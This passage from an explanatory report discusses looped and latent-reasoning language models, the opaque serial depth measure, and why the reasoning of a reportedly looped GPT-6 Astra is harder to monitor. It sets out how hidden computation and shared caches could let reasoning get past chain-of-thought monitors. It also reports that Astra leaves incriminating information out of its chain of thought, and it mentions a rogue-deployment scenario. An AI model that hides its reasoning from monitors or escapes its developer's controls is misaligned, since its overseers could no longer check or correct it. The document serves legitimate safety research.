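The training method gives a reason to expect this. An ordinary model chooses a discrete token at each step, and gradients can't pass back through that choice. The input to the next pass is a word whose meaning the model learned from human text. In Coconut and in looped models, gradients do pass through the vector carried from one pass to the next, so training can change the vector in any small way that helps the later computation, whether or not the change corresponds to a word. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considers this an especially likely way for a model's intermediate representations to become hard to monitor.

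Coconut and CODI are partly protected against this drift because they start from language models whose final hidden states already fit the output layer, and because their latent steps stand in for written ones. A model that learned latent reasoning from scratch would have neither protection. Liang and Pan's experiments support this explanation, since the last intermediate value could no longer be decoded once CODI stopped learning from written chains.

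Ouro looped throughout pretraining, yet it is still easy to decode at the end of each loop, where its training scored a prediction. Ease of decoding may therefore depend more on what the training rewards than on when looping begins, and a developer could train a large looped model the same way.

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, uses a different kind of latent reasoning. It refines a whole block of text repeatedly, passing continuous vectors from one round to the next alongside the text. According to Redwood Research, Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often work out what these vectors encode. Redwood predicts that such methods will become less effective as models grow.

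### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

*The Information* published its report on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who said that the model uses recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

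Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If that paraphrase is accurate, they effectively acknowledged some looping, although Pachocki's statement doesn't mention it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, considers looping in Astra highly likely but unconfirmed.

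Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of loops, which layers repeat, or whether the number of loops varies from token to token. It is also unclear whether training scored a prediction after each loop, as Ouro's did. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the findings on Ouro or Huginn are the better guide to Astra. The findings on Coconut and CODI are less relevant, because Astra still writes out a chain of thought.

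OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. As OpenAI notes, the monitoring evidence comes largely from adversarial tests, so it doesn't show how often Astra's reasoning would mislead a monitor in normal use.

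### Why did Astra's monitorability fall?

The reported looping could explain Astra's lower monitorability. If Astra can do more computation before each token, it needs to write down fewer of its steps. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 completed 10% of the tasks, for example, Astra would complete about 49%. Redwood Research says the cause of the lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

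The other explanation is that Astra is more capable. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons why monitoring is getting harder, and looping isn't one of them. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

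Raschka also favours the capability explanation. Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy, but stronger models often use fewer tokens because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He points out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, yet few people worry that Sol is much less interpretable than Luna. On this view, Astra's shorter chains could explain the decline even if looping contributed nothing.

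Chain length alone probably doesn't explain Astra's lower monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's technical safety report, as finding lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths". Astra's chains therefore tend to be less informative even at the same length as Sol's. This fits both explanations, because either a deeper model or a more capable one could do more reasoning between tokens without writing it out.

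The two explanations also overlap. Looping may be one reason Astra can solve more problems without writing, in which case Pachocki's third reason would include its effect. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, worked at OpenAI on finding the root cause, but the company doesn't appear to have published an analysis that separates the two explanations.

Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that compares looped and conventional models with about the same parameters, computation per token and cache size. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training compute to reach the same prediction error. Researchers could run a controlled comparison of monitoring by training such a pair to the same level of ability, teaching both models to write out their reasoning, and measuring how well monitors do on each.

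### Is looping just another way to add layers?

Raschka argues that looping resembles making a model deeper. His example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Each token passes through 44 layers, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model. The main difference is that the second pass reuses the weights of the first, which saves memory. Running 22 layers twice therefore seems no more alarming than running 44 separate layers.

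This is a good argument for a small, fixed number of loops. Redwood Research accepts that running 60 layers twice gives a similar depth to 120 separate layers. But looping makes it easier to add depth, since more loops don't require more weights, and some looped models can run more loops after training with the same weights. Open models have not become much deeper in recent years. By Redwood's estimate, even doubling depth through looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

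This affects how reassuring Pachocki's figure is. Hashim takes it as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 could do little in one pass. That interpretation is reasonable if Pachocki's measure captures the relevant depth. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, and a factor of two is a large change by Redwood's standard. Raschka also points out that the figure doesn't establish that Astra loops, because twice as many ordinary layers would fit it too.

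Much of the criticism is about what might follow Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, which could lead other companies to adopt looping and take it further. Raschka's comparison with extra layers doesn't address this concern, because it applies to the amount of looping in a particular model, not to how much future models will use.

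Redwood Research relies on the monitorability argument, that a model with little capacity for unwritten reasoning has to write out much of a long, dangerous plan. One of its examples is a rogue deployment, in which an AI runs inside its developer's systems without the usual controls. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris described this scenario in 2024. Redwood also expects deeply recurrent models to be harder to interpret because they may follow several threads of thought at once. Support for this prediction is weak so far, because good evidence of parallel threads comes only from very small networks trained from scratch.

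### Counting opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of unwritten computation called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret, such as a written token.

In Redwood Research's version, tokens count as interpretable only if their meanings come from pretraining on text or other material that people can understand. The developer must also not have added new kinds of output, such as raw hidden states, or modified the model to use tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify the tokens, even if it makes the chain of thought garbled. Under these rules, the depth can be calculated before training begins, but a model with low depth can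 still be unreadable.

For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a context of $n$ tokens, Redwood estimates the depth as

$$D \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big),$$

where $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. The expression in brackets is the number of dependent operations in one layer. It contains logarithms because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so that summing eight numbers takes only three rounds.

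Huginn's hidden states each have 5,280 numbers, so the first logarithm rounds up to 13. With a context of 4,096 tokens, the second logarithm is 12. Each layer contributes 4×13 + 12 + 17 = 81 operations. Huginn has four layers outside its loop and four inside, so $k$ loops apply $4 + 4k$ layers.

| Loops | Layers applied | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 648 |
| 16 | 68 | 5,508 |
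| 32 | 132 | 10,692 |
| 64 | 260 | 21,060 |

These figures are slightly too low because they leave out the matrix that joins the injected prompt to the hidden state at every loop. Among open models that write out their chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. With 64 loops, Huginn would exceed that depth despite having only eight physical layers.

In a continuous-thought model, the length of the opaque path is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of thoughts. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so six thoughts give a path of about 72 layers. A model with 1,000 thoughts would have a path 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. An ordinary chain of thought doesn't lengthen the opaque path, however long the chain is, because each written token ends the path.

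Opaque serial depth measures how much unwritten reasoning a model could do, which may be more than it does. Coconut has the same depth on ProsQA as on arithmetic, but its answers depend on its continuous thoughts only in arithmetic. Redwood also counts mixtures of words as opaque, although an overseer can list the words in a mixture and QwQ-32B mostly follows the highest-weighted one. A low depth is therefore more informative than a high one, because it limits how much unwritten reasoning the model could be doing.

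### When loops share a cache

The count for Huginn assumes that information can't travel from a late loop of one token to an early loop of the next. Whether this holds depends on the cache, where a transformer stores results from earlier tokens, called keys and values, for attention to reuse. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so information can't return to the bottom layer through the cache.

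A looped model can keep this property by storing separate keys and values for each loop, but this takes memory. Nanbeige's two passes need as much cache as 44 ordinary layers, so sharing weights doesn't reduce the cache size. Its developers tried using one cache for both passes, which halved the cache size, but Raschka reports that the model performed worse and that they released the version with separate caches.

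Geiping and colleagues describe a sharing scheme for Huginn in which later loops overwrite the entries stored by earlier ones. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five sets of entries. Loop 6 then overwrites the entry from loop 1, loop 7 overwrites the entry from loop 2, and so on. In the first loop for the next token, the model reads what loop 6 stored for the previous token, so it can use a result that took five loops to compute without that result first being turned into a word.

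This can happen at every token, and each token can add about five loops to the path. After 1,000 tokens, the longest opaque path would contain about 5,000 loops, compared with ten if each loop had its own cache. Even with a limit on the number of loops per token, the written tokens could in principle be filler while the reasoning continued in the cache.

A trained model may not use such a path. Huginn's accuracy on GSM8k barely changed when each token could attend only to the final-loop versions of earlier tokens, so it can at least work with such a cache. But Wang and Reid found that its hidden state retains information for only about two loops after the prompt changes, which is some reason to doubt that it carries long calculations from token to token. A model trained with a shared cache might learn to do so. A direct test would replace the shared entries with those from another problem,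 keep the written tokens the same, and check whether the answer changes to match the new entries.

Other designs create such a path deliberately. Raschka describes the *Full-bandwidth transformer* (August 2026), which combines each new token's embedding with the previous token's final hidden state. A 1-billion-parameter base model with this feedback wrote shorter solutions to math problems without losing accuracy, although the difference disappeared after instruction tuning. The experiment didn't test whether the shorter solutions were less faithful.

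Astra's cache design matters as much as its number of loops, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed either. Pachocki's statement rules out long hidden paths between tokens if "depth of the computation graph" covers a whole response, but not if it covers only the computation for a single token.

### Later disclosures

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports in the system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that chain-of-thought monitoring has become less effective again in some tests. Outsiders can't attribute this to looping either, because they don't know whether the architecture changed between the two models.

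Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account and, in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny having been the source for *The Information*. They had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable.

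Outside evaluators have gained some access since Astra's release, but companies still restrict what evaluators can learn or publish. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff access similar to that of its employees, but those employees are not supposed to share information with METR on some subjects, including model architectures.

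Redwood Research wants companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their models. A company could do this without releasing the rest of the design, as long as it stated the model's maximum number of loops and whether that maximum applies to each token or to a whole response. That would settle the uncertainty over Pachocki's figure, but researchers would still need access to Astra's hidden states to test whether its loops can be decoded.
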